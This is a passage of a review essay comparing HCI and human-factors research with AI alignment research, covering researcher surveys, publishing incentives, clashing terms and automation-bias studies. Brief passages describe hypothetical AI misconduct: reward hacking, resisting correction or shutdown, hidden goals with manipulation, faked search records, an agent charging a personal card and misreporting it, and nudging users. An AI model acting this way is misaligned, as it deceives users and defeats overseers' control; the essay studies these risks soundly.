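where each subtraction applies only if the description in brackets does. The technical coefficient has a p-value of .017, so a difference this large would be fairly unlikely if the two groups had the same preferences. Governance researchers fell between them (−0.24), but that difference could more easily be chance (p = .084).

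By this model, sociotechnical researchers favour human methods by 0.74 points for a serious present risk, and technical researchers by 0.42. For extinction, a serious future risk, technical researchers' preference falls to 0.09, which is almost none. It becomes clearly negative (−0.29) only for the decline of languages. Technical researchers were therefore less enthusiastic about human studies than sociotechnical researchers, but far from hostile to them.

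These numbers also depend on which methods were offered. For extinction, one option was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI systems and noticed worrying behaviour. A researcher might reasonably expect little from those interviews and still value experiments on how well people supervise a model.

Technical researchers also reported collaborating across disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers. But every group rated its interest in human research higher than its practice, for every type of method, which suggests that at least some researchers want to do more. The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because participants rated their practice from "never" to "always" and their interest from "definitely not" to "definitely", and the two scales may not match. It is also easier to express interest in a study than to run one.

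Bo and colleagues also asked how strongly various barriers had affected people's ability to do human research, and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | All participants | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
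| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Concerns about publication | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Concerns about career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Lack of time ranked first, and doubts about the value of human research ranked near the bottom, even among technical researchers. But lack of time partly reflects priorities, since someone who considered a human study essential would drop something else to run it. Being too busy is also easier to admit than thinking the study didn't matter. Uncertainty about methods is more revealing, because technical researchers rated it 1.9 and sociotechnical researchers only 0.87.

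Human research is plainly more expensive on average than computational work, and it takes longer. One technical researcher interviewed had planned a human-AI interaction study using neuroscience methods, at an estimated $300,000, and abandoned it after losing a major grant. Another interviewee put the cost of computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". Each figure is one person's estimate, and the second can hardly include salaries. Many human studies also need no neuroscience and would cost far less than $300,000. The ratio of 300 to 1 is therefore an extreme case. On time, one interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies and wanted to go back to benchmarks, which take a few months "and then it's done".

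Some interviewees had substantive objections to research with human participants. A policy manager called existing randomised trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed". Others doubted the usual measures of trust, or pointed out that developers update models too often for human studies to keep up. Other reasons for avoiding it had more to do with taste or status. Interviewees described human data as messy, and one technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research".

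The sample probably overrepresents researchers who favour human studies. Interviewees had volunteered, so the most sceptical researchers may have stayed away. Only 7 of the 93 survey participants worked in industry, where much alignment research happens, and most participants were in North America or Europe. The researchers who ran the study all have experience of human studies and mostly come from HCI or related fields. They suggest that a sample with more sceptics would have shown larger differences between disciplines, which is plausible but untested. Their categories are broader than HCI and alignment, since "technical" covers model training and evaluation in general, and "sociotechnical" includes empirical research on fairness.

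Bo and colleagues do not want every AI researcher to run human studies. They warn that if funders or conferences merely require human participants, untrained researchers will produce "human-washing", weak studies that only look like evidence. HCI once had a similar problem in reverse. It began with mostly quantitative methods, and advocates of interview and field studies had to argue for years that reviewers should judge such work by its own standards.

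### Publishing and careers

HCI and machine learning have similar formal publishing systems. Grudin noted in 2009 that selective conferences had replaced journals as the final place of publication for most American computer science research, and that high rejection rates were weakening the conferences' sense of community. But machine-learning researchers now post most papers online first. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time of a conference, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter.

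Alignment researchers often find even machine-learning conferences too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years feel they should act instead of "standing around writing". Similarly, AI researchers in 1970 saw little point in improving interfaces that they expected intelligent machines to make obsolete soon. In both cases, a short forecast makes slow research, including research about people, look like a waste of time, though the forecasts may be better now.

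CHI is poorly suited to researchers who want to publish quickly, because it meets once a year and a human study needs ethics approval and participants before there is anything to submit. CHI and ICML also have different standards of proof, so a paper that combines a new training method with interviews could disappoint reviewers at both. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that the incompatible publication norms of HCI and theoretical AI made it harder to establish credibility between the two fields.

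Career worries averaged only 0.93 out of 4 in the survey, but some cases were severe, especially among students, who depend on one supervisor. One doctoral student, whose adviser was interested only in benchmarks and general AI, planned to "shoehorn in" sociotechnical questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another participant's mentors opposed any work with human subjects.

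Many alignment researchers don't publish in academic venues at all. Krueger reported in 2023 that those outside universities said they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. An outside reviewer is one of the few people likely to tell an author about work they have overlooked in another field. Forum readers who have all read the same things are less likely to notice the omission.

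The forums are also hard to enter. To join the AI Alignment Forum, researchers need the trust of existing members, which they can earn by posting good alignment research on LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. An established HCI professor who wanted to comment on a paper there might have to start on LessWrong.

### Who should learn whose methods?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who works on both data visualisation and machine learning, discussed these incentives in a 2024 blog post. Hullman recalled that HCI researchers were annoyed when Michael Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called for a new "human-centric engineering discipline", since many of them believed they already had one. Some responded by founding centres for human-centred AI, while others were left resenting "wheels being reinvented".

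Hullman thinks HCI has a lot to offer alignment, but not the kind of help that machine-learning researchers want. She compares the situation to statistical consulting, where clients often bring a messy dataset and ask for the right technique when the most valuable advice would be to collect different data. Alignment researchers have narrow questions about human feedback, such as how to lay out a comparison between two answers or how much to ask of each rater. An HCI researcher could help with these, but Hullman suspects that an expert in psychophysics (the study of how people perceive and compare stimuli) or decision science would help more. Machine-learning researchers could probably work out the answers themselves, and might save time by doing so.

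Hullman sees HCI's distinctive contribution as finding out what different groups of people need before building anything, and accepting that their values will conflict. Taking this approach seriously might mean redesigning AI products from the ground up. The average alignment researcher has little incentive to invite such advice, because the collaboration would be slow and messy and competitors would not wait for it.

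Hullman therefore puts the burden on HCI researchers. In Hullman's view, those who hope to transform machine learning should first learn enough of it to make concrete suggestions, and then publish them where machine-learning researchers will read them. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, that HCI courses must change to deal with the particular difficulties of human-AI interaction.

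Hullman's advice is sensible for an individual but less convincing as a rule for whole fields. Alignment researchers who design experiments in which people judge AI answers are the ones entering someone else's field, so by Hullman's principle they should learn its methods. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees wanted HCI and social science researchers to approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

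A reader familiar with alignment research also objected to the post, arguing that typical alignment researchers see the user interface as one of many places where an advanced system could fail, and worry more about the others. For example, a model might develop a hidden goal and manipulate people to achieve it, and better interface design would not obviously prevent that. Hullman replied that HCI covers far more than the interface, but conceded that it won't solve many of the problems that machine-learning researchers call alignment.

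### Ignorance, cost and disagreement

The expense of human research explains why alignment researchers run few human studies. It explains much less about why they cite so few, since reading an existing experiment takes an afternoon. Bo and colleagues found that time and money matter most, but they asked about running studies, so their finding doesn't necessarily apply to citing them.

Alignment researchers have also neglected other technical fields, which helps test explanations for their distance from human-computer interaction. In 2018 *AI safety via debate* proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The paper did not mention about two decades of AI research on argumentative dialogues, which sets formal rules for what each side may claim, when it may reply and how the outcome is determined. Other researchers later used such rules to formalise the proposal. Alignment papers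 on learning human values have also made little use of computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

These literatures are mathematical, and nobody needs participants, ethics approval or a large grant to use them, so neither the expense of human research nor a distaste for it can explain why alignment papers rarely cite them. Unfamiliarity is a better explanation, and differences in vocabulary contribute to it. Someone who searches for "scalable oversight" is unlikely to find a paper about "persuasion dialogues", and could easily miss research on supervisory control or automation bias for the same reason. This unfamiliarity isn't inevitable, however. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an alignment paper from 2020, thoroughly reviewed earlier work on game theory and multi-agent systems.

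Real disagreement about which problems matter justifies many missing citations. A paper on human psychology doesn't need a paragraph about mice, even if the researchers should know that work on mice exists. Similarly, a paper about the internal circuits of a neural network can ignore most research on simpler models, and a method for detecting hidden goals may not draw on CHI research at all. But this disagreement is a poor excuse when a paper's conclusion depends on how well people judge a model's answers. A reasonable minimum for such a paper would be a quick search for closely related work under other names, and a sentence or two about whatever turns up.

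There is much less evidence on why HCI researchers overlook alignment papers. The difficulty of the mathematics probably plays some part, as does alignment researchers' habit of publishing on forums that HCI researchers have no professional reason to read. Some HCI researchers also regard alignment as a new name for human-centred computing, so they may expect to learn little from it. The expense of human studies doesn't explain the neglect, since HCI researchers already run them.

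## Do the two fields mean the same thing by alignment, trust and evaluation?

HCI and alignment researchers use many of the same words but often mean different things by them. Most alignment researchers treat alignment as a property that a model acquires in training, and test for it by scoring the model's outputs. HCI researchers who use the word usually mean something that a person and a system work out during use. Similarly, "trust" and "evaluation" sometimes refer to the model and sometimes to the person using it. A literature search in one field can therefore miss relevant work in the other, or return work that only looks relevant.

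Alignment researchers use terms loosely among themselves too. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that definitions of value alignment varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing, and that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

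### Is alignment a kind of human-centred computing?

In *HCC Is All You Need*, a paper of little more than a page, Gilbert (2024) argues that human-centred computing (HCC) already studies what alignment researchers call alignment. HCC is an established academic field, and Gilbert defines it to include all of HCI. Gilbert sees alignment as making a complex technology do what people want, which HCC researchers have worked on for more than 40 years. They have asked which people count, how to find out what those people want, how stable their wishes are, whether they can help with the design, and how to tell if the result is good for them. Anyone who trains a reward model has to answer most of these questions, if only by default. Gilbert wants alignment researchers to use HCC's theories and methods "instead of re-inventing them under new names", and suggests that the word "alignment" may be unnecessary.

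Gilbert also puts the argument as an equation, "in an effort to observe norms":

{(AI, L) : L ∈ 𝓛, AI ∈ arg min ∫ L(AI′, h) dh} ⊂ HCC

Here h is something people want, and the loss L measures how far a system falls short of it. 𝓛 is a family of such measures. The integral adds up the loss over everything people want, and "arg min" picks out the systems with the lowest total. Gilbert claims that all such systems belong to HCC. The equation is a joke at machine learning's expense, but it shows that the argument starts with a system that already minimises the loss and leaves out whether training will produce one, which is the subject of much alignment research.

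Training can fail in this way even when no user is involved. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) separates outer alignment, specifying the right purpose, from inner alignment, getting the system to adopt that purpose robustly. Suppose developers train a warehouse robot to take parcels to the loading bay, and the bay has a green door in every training warehouse. The robot may learn to go to green doors. Interviews with warehouse staff would not have exposed the problem, because the developers already knew what they wanted and rewarded the right thing, but a test with a red door might have.

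McKinlay and colleagues found that two related worries are among the main motives for value alignment research. One is reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its stated objective. The other is incorrigibility, in which a capable system resists correction or shutdown because either would stop it from achieving its goal.

Gilbert attributes the rise of the word "alignment" to "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters", and addresses only the "more sensible" work now under way in universities and companies. But the two are hard to separate. About a quarter of the papers in McKinlay and colleagues' first round of analysis cited Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. Gilbert's own example of a sensible problem is learning a reward that matches what users want, and the source cited for it is a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues that also deals with tasks too complex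 for people to judge unaided.

It is more useful to ask whether HCC's methods help with a problem than whether somebody wants it solved. A defender of Gilbert could answer that HCC covers inner alignment too, because somebody always wants the robot to find the loading bay, but by that definition HCC would also cover bridge-building, since people want bridges to stand. HCC's methods should help wherever success depends on what people want or how well they judge, which includes RLHF and much of scalable oversight. They offer little help with the green door. Gilbert is therefore right about a large part of alignment research, but not all of it, even if "sensible" excludes every worry about superintelligence.

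### From Norman's two gulfs to three kinds of alignment

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) translates between the fields in more detail. It starts from a standard idea in HCI, Donald Norman's two gulfs that a person has to cross to use a machine. The Gulf of Execution lies between what the person wants and the input that will make the machine do it. The Gulf of Evaluation lies between the machine's current state and the person's understanding of that state. Someone shortening a document crosses the first by finding the delete command, and the second by checking whether the right words have gone.

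With recent AI, people describe the outcome they want and leave the system to choose the operations. Terry and colleagues therefore divide alignment into three parts, which follow the steps of an exchange:

- Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should produce. The doctor who asks whether two drugs are safe together might read the system's restatement of her question and notice that it omits the patient's kidney condition.
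- Process alignment is agreement on how the system should produce it. She might restrict the system to certain medical databases.
- Evaluation alignment means helping her to check the result and, ideally, to understand it. She could confirm the answer in a drug reference without understanding why the two drugs interact, so Terry and colleagues treat comprehension as a stronger requirement than verification.

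Terry and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on Norman. Specification corresponds to the Gulf of Execution and checking to the Gulf of Evaluation. Process corresponds mainly to the Gulf of Execution but also partly to the Gulf of Evaluation, because a record of the system's steps can help the user both control the work and check it.

Norman thought designers could bridge his gulfs, but Terry and colleagues suspect that no design could fully bridge theirs if the AI were capable enough, because people might be unable to verify or understand its work. Alignment researchers developed scalable oversight for the same problem. Terry and colleagues expect two of its methods, debate and recursive reward modelling, to also produce systems whose outputs ordinary users find easier to evaluate. This is plausible but untested. A user who sees only the finished answer may hear none of the objections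 that an opponent raised before the debate's judge.

Terry and colleagues also deliberately limit the scheme to one person using an AI system for a particular goal, and leave AI safety, reward hacking and deceptive AI largely to others. A deceptive system could restate the doctor's question correctly, show her a false record of its search and supply convincing references, so she would believe she had reached all three kinds of alignment.

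Later attempts to join the fields have relied heavily on this scheme. *SPEAR* keeps its three parts and adds two that concern change over time: how a system adapts to its user, and how users adjust their expectations of the system. In one example that concerns both fields, a user asks an AI agent to book a flight, and the agent finds that the company payment account has expired. It charges the user's personal card instead and reports only that the flight is booked. An alignment researcher might call this an unintended side effect. *SPEAR* connects it with older HCI research on when a system should act and when it should ask first.

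### Should people adapt to AI?

Shen and colleagues reviewed the literature of both fields to give them a shared vocabulary, and NeurIPS published the result in 2025 as *Position*. The researchers started with about 34,200 papers from 2019 to January 2024 and narrowed them to 2,136 by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They then kept the 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as which human values researchers had tried to build into AI and how interfaces could support collaboration with it.

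The description of the keyword search cannot be quite complete. Papers supposedly passed if they contained at least one listed term, but the list includes "human", "model" and "algorithm", and those words alone would have admitted far more than 6% of machine-learning papers. The researchers probably required a combination of terms.

Thirteen people from several disciplines, divided into an HCI team and a machine-learning and language team, analysed the papers. The lead author read all 411, and a second person coded each one independently. The two coders later recorded which topics in the final framework each paper addressed, and they agreed 78% of the time. That figure includes agreement by chance, which could be common if most papers address few of the topics.

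The selection favours work that already lies between the fields. Shen and colleagues excluded studies without interaction between people and AI, which removed much technical alignment research. They also excluded self-driving vehicles and physical robots and did not search the journal *Human Factors*, which left out much of the research on automation.

Within this middle ground, the two fields collected different things from people. Machine-learning and language researchers mostly asked for ratings, rankings and written feedback, and used the answers as training data. HCI researchers also collected sketches, location data and other signals, usually while people were using a finished system. They analysed this data to understand the people, and rarely studied ratings and rankings, which RLHF depends on. In most studies of collaboration, HCI researchers also assumed the AI was less capable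 than the person, while scalable oversight starts from nearly the opposite assumption.

These findings help explain why McKinlay and colleagues found no research explicitly aimed at improving how people express their values, goals and preferences, even though they considered this a fundamental challenge. They included only papers that tried to define value alignment and discussed the difficulty of achieving it. An HCI paper on a better way to tell an image generator what to draw would probably do neither, so they would have excluded it.

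Shen and colleagues mainly propose that alignment should run in both directions. "Aligning AI to humans" covers the usual work of building human values into systems. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people learn to understand, criticise and work with AI, and how society responds to it, including through regulation. Shen and colleagues want people to keep control and spot a system's errors, though the second phrase could easily be misread as asking people to obey AI.

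Even so, the proposal has two weaknesses. First, if alignment includes AI literacy courses and regulation, it is hard to distinguish from AI policy in general. Second, adaptation can be harmful. McKinlay and colleagues list changes in human values among the risks that motivate alignment research, so some alignment researchers would see it as a failure if a population adjusted its values to suit AI. *SPEAR* handles this better because it does not count adaptation as an improvement in itself. For example, a user who comes to expect an agent to remember a preference has adapted to the agent, but the expectation is wrong if the agent forgets.

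### Alignment as a property of joint work

By 2026 some machine-learning researchers were defining alignment in terms close to HCI's. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, drew on a workshop in September 2025 that brought together 70 people, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. Like *SPEAR*, they object that standard methods reduce people to a source of labels. In simplified form, those methods train a model to maximise the average value of

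r(x, y),

where x is a request, y is the model's output and r is the reward model's score. Chen and colleagues would instead maximise the average value of

Σ r(x_t, h_t, m_t, past),

where h_t and m_t are what the person and the model do at step t, and "past" is everything that happened between them before. The sum runs over the whole piece of work. If a programmer accepts faulty code because earlier suggestions were good, the first formula may record a satisfied user, while the second can count the later cost of the fault. A clarifying question that annoys the programmer now might raise the total.

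They also define complementarity as a person and a model doing better together than either would alone. If the programmer can fix 60% of a set of bugs and the model 70%, the pair must fix more than 70% to qualify.

The new formula makes the goal clearer but harder to specify. Developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer, but there is no agreed way to score months of joint work. Under this formula, the model can also raise its score by influencing the person's behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might withhold information or nudge users towards goals they never endorsed. Reward hacking, which Terry and colleagues left out of their scheme, is therefore a central problem for the HCI version of alignment too.

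Chen and colleagues answer two objections about where this research belongs. The first is that it should be left to HCI and human factors. They reply that an AI system can change what people notice, check and delegate, so redesigning the work around it may not be enough, and developers may have to train the system differently. The second is that autonomous systems should come first. They reply that their approach complements work on those systems and doesn't replace it, which allows for a division of labour. Their paper also cites Lee and See on trust in automation and Grudin on the split between AI and HCI, so alignment researchers who look for the older literature can find it. But the participants had applied to attend a workshop on human-AI teams, so their views may be unusual among alignment researchers.

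### Six pairs of terms

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) matches several terms from interaction research with terms from AI safety. The table below compares a different set of six pairs, none of which is an exact match.

| Alignment research | HCI and human factors | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: training models to act as people intend, the machine-learning definition that *SPEAR* reports | User-centred design: fitting a system to its users, for example by showing what an action will do before they take it, a principle Terry and colleagues cite | Overlap |
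| Scalable oversight: reducing the time and effort of supervision and assisting supervisors, according to Shen and colleagues | Supervisory control: one person overseeing a largely automatic process, a topic HFES lists for *Human Factors* | Overlap |
| Annotator or judge: a person who rates outputs to help train a model, as Terry and colleagues describe raters | User: a person who checks an output against their own goal, also in Terry and colleagues | Overlap |
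| Sycophancy: telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy; Shen and colleagues describe the wider problem of systems that pursue approval as a proxy goal | Flattery: insincere or excessive praise; *SPEAR* cites the wider research on people's social responses to computers | Overlap |
| Calibration of a model: confidence that matches accuracy, as in the "calibrated uncertainty" that Vishwarupe and colleagues want systems to show | Calibrated trust: expectations and reliance that fit a system's actual abilities, as in *SPEAR* | Mostly sound alike |
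| Benchmark evaluation: scoring a model's outputs on fixed inputs, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues | User evaluation: measuring performance, workload and satisfaction when people work with a system, according to Shen and colleagues | Mostly sound alike |

A search for "user-centred design" will miss most alignment papers, because they describe training methods rather than a design process. A search for "alignment" in computing research also returns unrelated papers. Shen and colleagues had to exclude papers on alignment between languages, between database entries and between images and text.

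**Scalable oversight and supervisory control.** In supervisory control, an operator watching an automated plant usually knows what a fault looks like but may not notice it in time, whereas in scalable oversight, a person overseeing a highly capable model may look at an error and fail to recognise it. The two problems are most similar when the overseer's time is the main constraint, as in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 description of scalable oversight. Work on supervisory control is also hard to search for, because engineers use the same term for a branch of control theory that need not involve people.

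Users and paid raters both read an output and decide whether it is good, so findings about one group may apply to the other. But a user knows what they wanted and has to live with the result, while a rater must guess what someone else wanted. The rater's errors can also affect everyone who uses the model. Searches for "user" will miss papers about "annotators", "raters" or "labellers". "Judge" is a worse search term, because in benchmark papers the judge is often another language model.

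Sycophancy and flattery overlap, as when a model praises a weak essay, but a model can also be sycophantic without flattering anyone, for example by accepting a user's false claim without objection. Sycophancy also usually means a habit a model learned in training, whereas an HCI experimenter can write flattering messages into a program on purpose. HCI papers on the subject may use "praise" or "social responses to computers", so a search for "sycophancy" could miss them.

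"Calibration" can describe a model's confidence or a user's trust. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A user who accepts 100 of those answers will still rely on about 20 wrong ones. Another model might always state 99% confidence but be right only 70% of the time. That model is badly calibrated, but a user who has learned to discount its claims could have well-calibrated trust in it. A search for "calibration" will find papers on both and may lead readers to confuse them, while a search for "model calibration" will miss studies of "appropriate reliance".

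Even researchers who try to connect the fields mix up properties of a system with how people respond to it. Shen and colleagues use "trustworthiness" for whether people decide to trust an AI system and "AI reliability" partly for how much people rely on it, though both words ordinarily describe the system. Chen and colleagues follow older research on human teams, in which trust includes beliefs about a partner's competence, benevolence and integrity. The difference between competence and benevolence resembles the one alignment researchers draw between what a model can do and what it aims at, so the two fields may find more common ground there than in the word "calibration".

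Vishwarupe and colleagues compare two hypothetical medical services built on the same model. One gives patients the model's first answer, while the other has the model collect the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. Both services would get the same score on a benchmark that tests only the model, though they would handle a patient's question very differently.

They also had two trained coders examine 16 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks scored whether an output helps users check it. Several gave the evaluator checklists or explanations from an automated judge, but those help the evaluator score outputs rather than help users check them. The coders' criteria came partly from Terry and colleagues' account of evaluation alignment, so benchmarks built for other purposes were likely to do badly. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that different criteria would have produced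 a different audit. Still, a search for "alignment evaluation" will turn up many tests of whether a model's answers are good, and could easily miss studies of whether people can tell if the answers are good, which are more likely to appear under "user study", "decision support" or "human-AI team performance".

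## What did human factors and HCI already know about relying on machines?

Human factors researchers studied whether people notice a machine's mistakes decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human ratings. By 2010 they had described in fair detail how people miss these mistakes, drawing mostly on process plants and cockpits. HCI researchers later asked similar questions about machine-learning systems that give advice, and measured how often the advice helps.

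### Why automation makes the remaining job harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) drew on existing research about process plants and flight decks and reported no new experiment. Designers of an automated plant may regard its operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

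Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. They will also know too little about what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that much time.

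Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Managers sometimes make operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm works better, though someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken.

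A deeper problem arises when the computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if operators lack the judgement to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should trust their judgement of the results. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", and alignment researchers later worked on a version of it called scalable oversight.

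Bainbridge suggested several remedies, most of them expensive. Operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Engineers could build automatic systems that fail obviously, instead of compensating for a fault until it is out of control. They could also make the computer use decision methods and speeds that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems might require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

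### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley named these failures in 1997. They define "use" as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) summarises disuse as under-use. Abuse occurs when designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without enough regard for how people will perform. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation, much as Bainbridge had described, and can encourage both misuse and disuse.

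In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Searching both literatures for "misuse" can be confusing because AI safety researchers normally use the word for deliberate harm, such as writing malware with a model's help.

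In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argued that misuse and disuse may depend partly on trust, especially when automation is too complex for its users to understand fully, because people respond to computers in some of the ways they respond to other people. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches what a system can do, which may mean reducing trust. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific. A doctor who trusts a system equally on common and rare drugs may have the right level of trust on average, but will rely on it too much for the rare ones if it is less reliable on them.

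### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with an automated aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events.

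Half the students had an aid that announced the events and displayed what to do. The experimenters warned them that it could make mistakes. According to Aviation Today (2000), both groups were told that their ordinary instruments were completely reliable, so a student in doubt could always check them.

The aid worked properly on 88 events. On another six it displayed nothing, so students could make an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. On the remaining six it displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and a student who obeyed it made a commission error.

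Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. But they did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses, with the two middle rows calculated from the error rates and totals.

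| What the aid did | Events | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong prompt | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Compared with people without the aid, its users gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in these figures that is true only of the 12 events on which it failed. At the same error rates, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed on about 20% of events, though people might then have watched it more closely. The totals also treat all events as equally important, whereas in a real cockpit one missed fault could easily matter more than eleven routine button presses.

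The students obeyed most of the wrong instructions even though, on average, they underrated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but a low opinion of the aid was not enough to make people check it.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, although that person also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Only explaining the two kinds of error in advance had an effect. It cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left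 omission errors about as common as before. This makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction but not a missing one.

The laboratory participants were students whose mistakes endangered nobody, but Skitka reports that a parallel study with crews of pilots also found automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both automation bias and complacency (monitoring automation too little) affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency appears mostly when other tasks compete for people's attention, and simple practice doesn't remove it. They saw the two as overlapping results of where people direct their attention, so raising people's confidence in their own judgement would probably not be enough to prevent either.

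### How to count overreliance and underreliance

In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and decides whether to follow it. The person does this first without explanations, then with explanations on a similar set of questions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right answers | 76 | 79 |
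| Rejects right answers | 4 | 1 |
| Follows wrong answers | 14 | 18 |
| Rejects wrong answers | 6 | 2 |
| Agreement with the AI | 90 | 97 |
| Correct outcomes | 82 | 81 |

Overreliance, or accepting the AI's wrong answers, rises from 14 of 20 (70%) without explanations to 18 of 20 (90%) with them. Underreliance, or rejecting the AI's right answers, falls from 4 of 80 (5%) to 1 of 80 (about 1%). With explanations, the person therefore accepts three more right answers but also four more wrong ones, and so makes one more mistake overall. In a study that measured only agreement, this would look like an improvement from 90 to 97.

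The share of correct outcomes depends on three numbers:

correct = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o),

where a is the AI's accuracy, u is the rate of underreliance and o is the rate of overreliance. Without explanations this gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. The person improves on the AI only if they correct more of its mistakes than they introduce, and here they correct six and introduce four.

This becomes harder as the AI improves. If its accuracy rises to 95% and the person's habits stay the same, the share of final decisions that are right is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 92%. That is better than before, but the person would do better by accepting every answer. Unless they got better at catching wrong answers, their checking would help only if they rejected fewer than about 1.6% of the right ones.

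The formula assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one. That holds for yes-or-no questions but not for most real work. A programmer who correctly distrusts a piece of code may still replace it with something worse.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many researchers hoped that people would spot an AI's mistakes if it explained its answers, and several studies found that explanations did improve people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, saw it as a weakness of these studies that the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people in this situation can improve by accepting all of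 the AI's answers, which raises the question of why they are involved at all.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, screened out many, and had the rest either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. After each review, all the workers doing that task learned whether they had been right. They earned a small amount for each correct decision and a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by simply following the AI.

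On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation of the answer. The one-point difference could easily be chance (p = .24). People with AI were more accurate than people or AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the confidence scores did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them.

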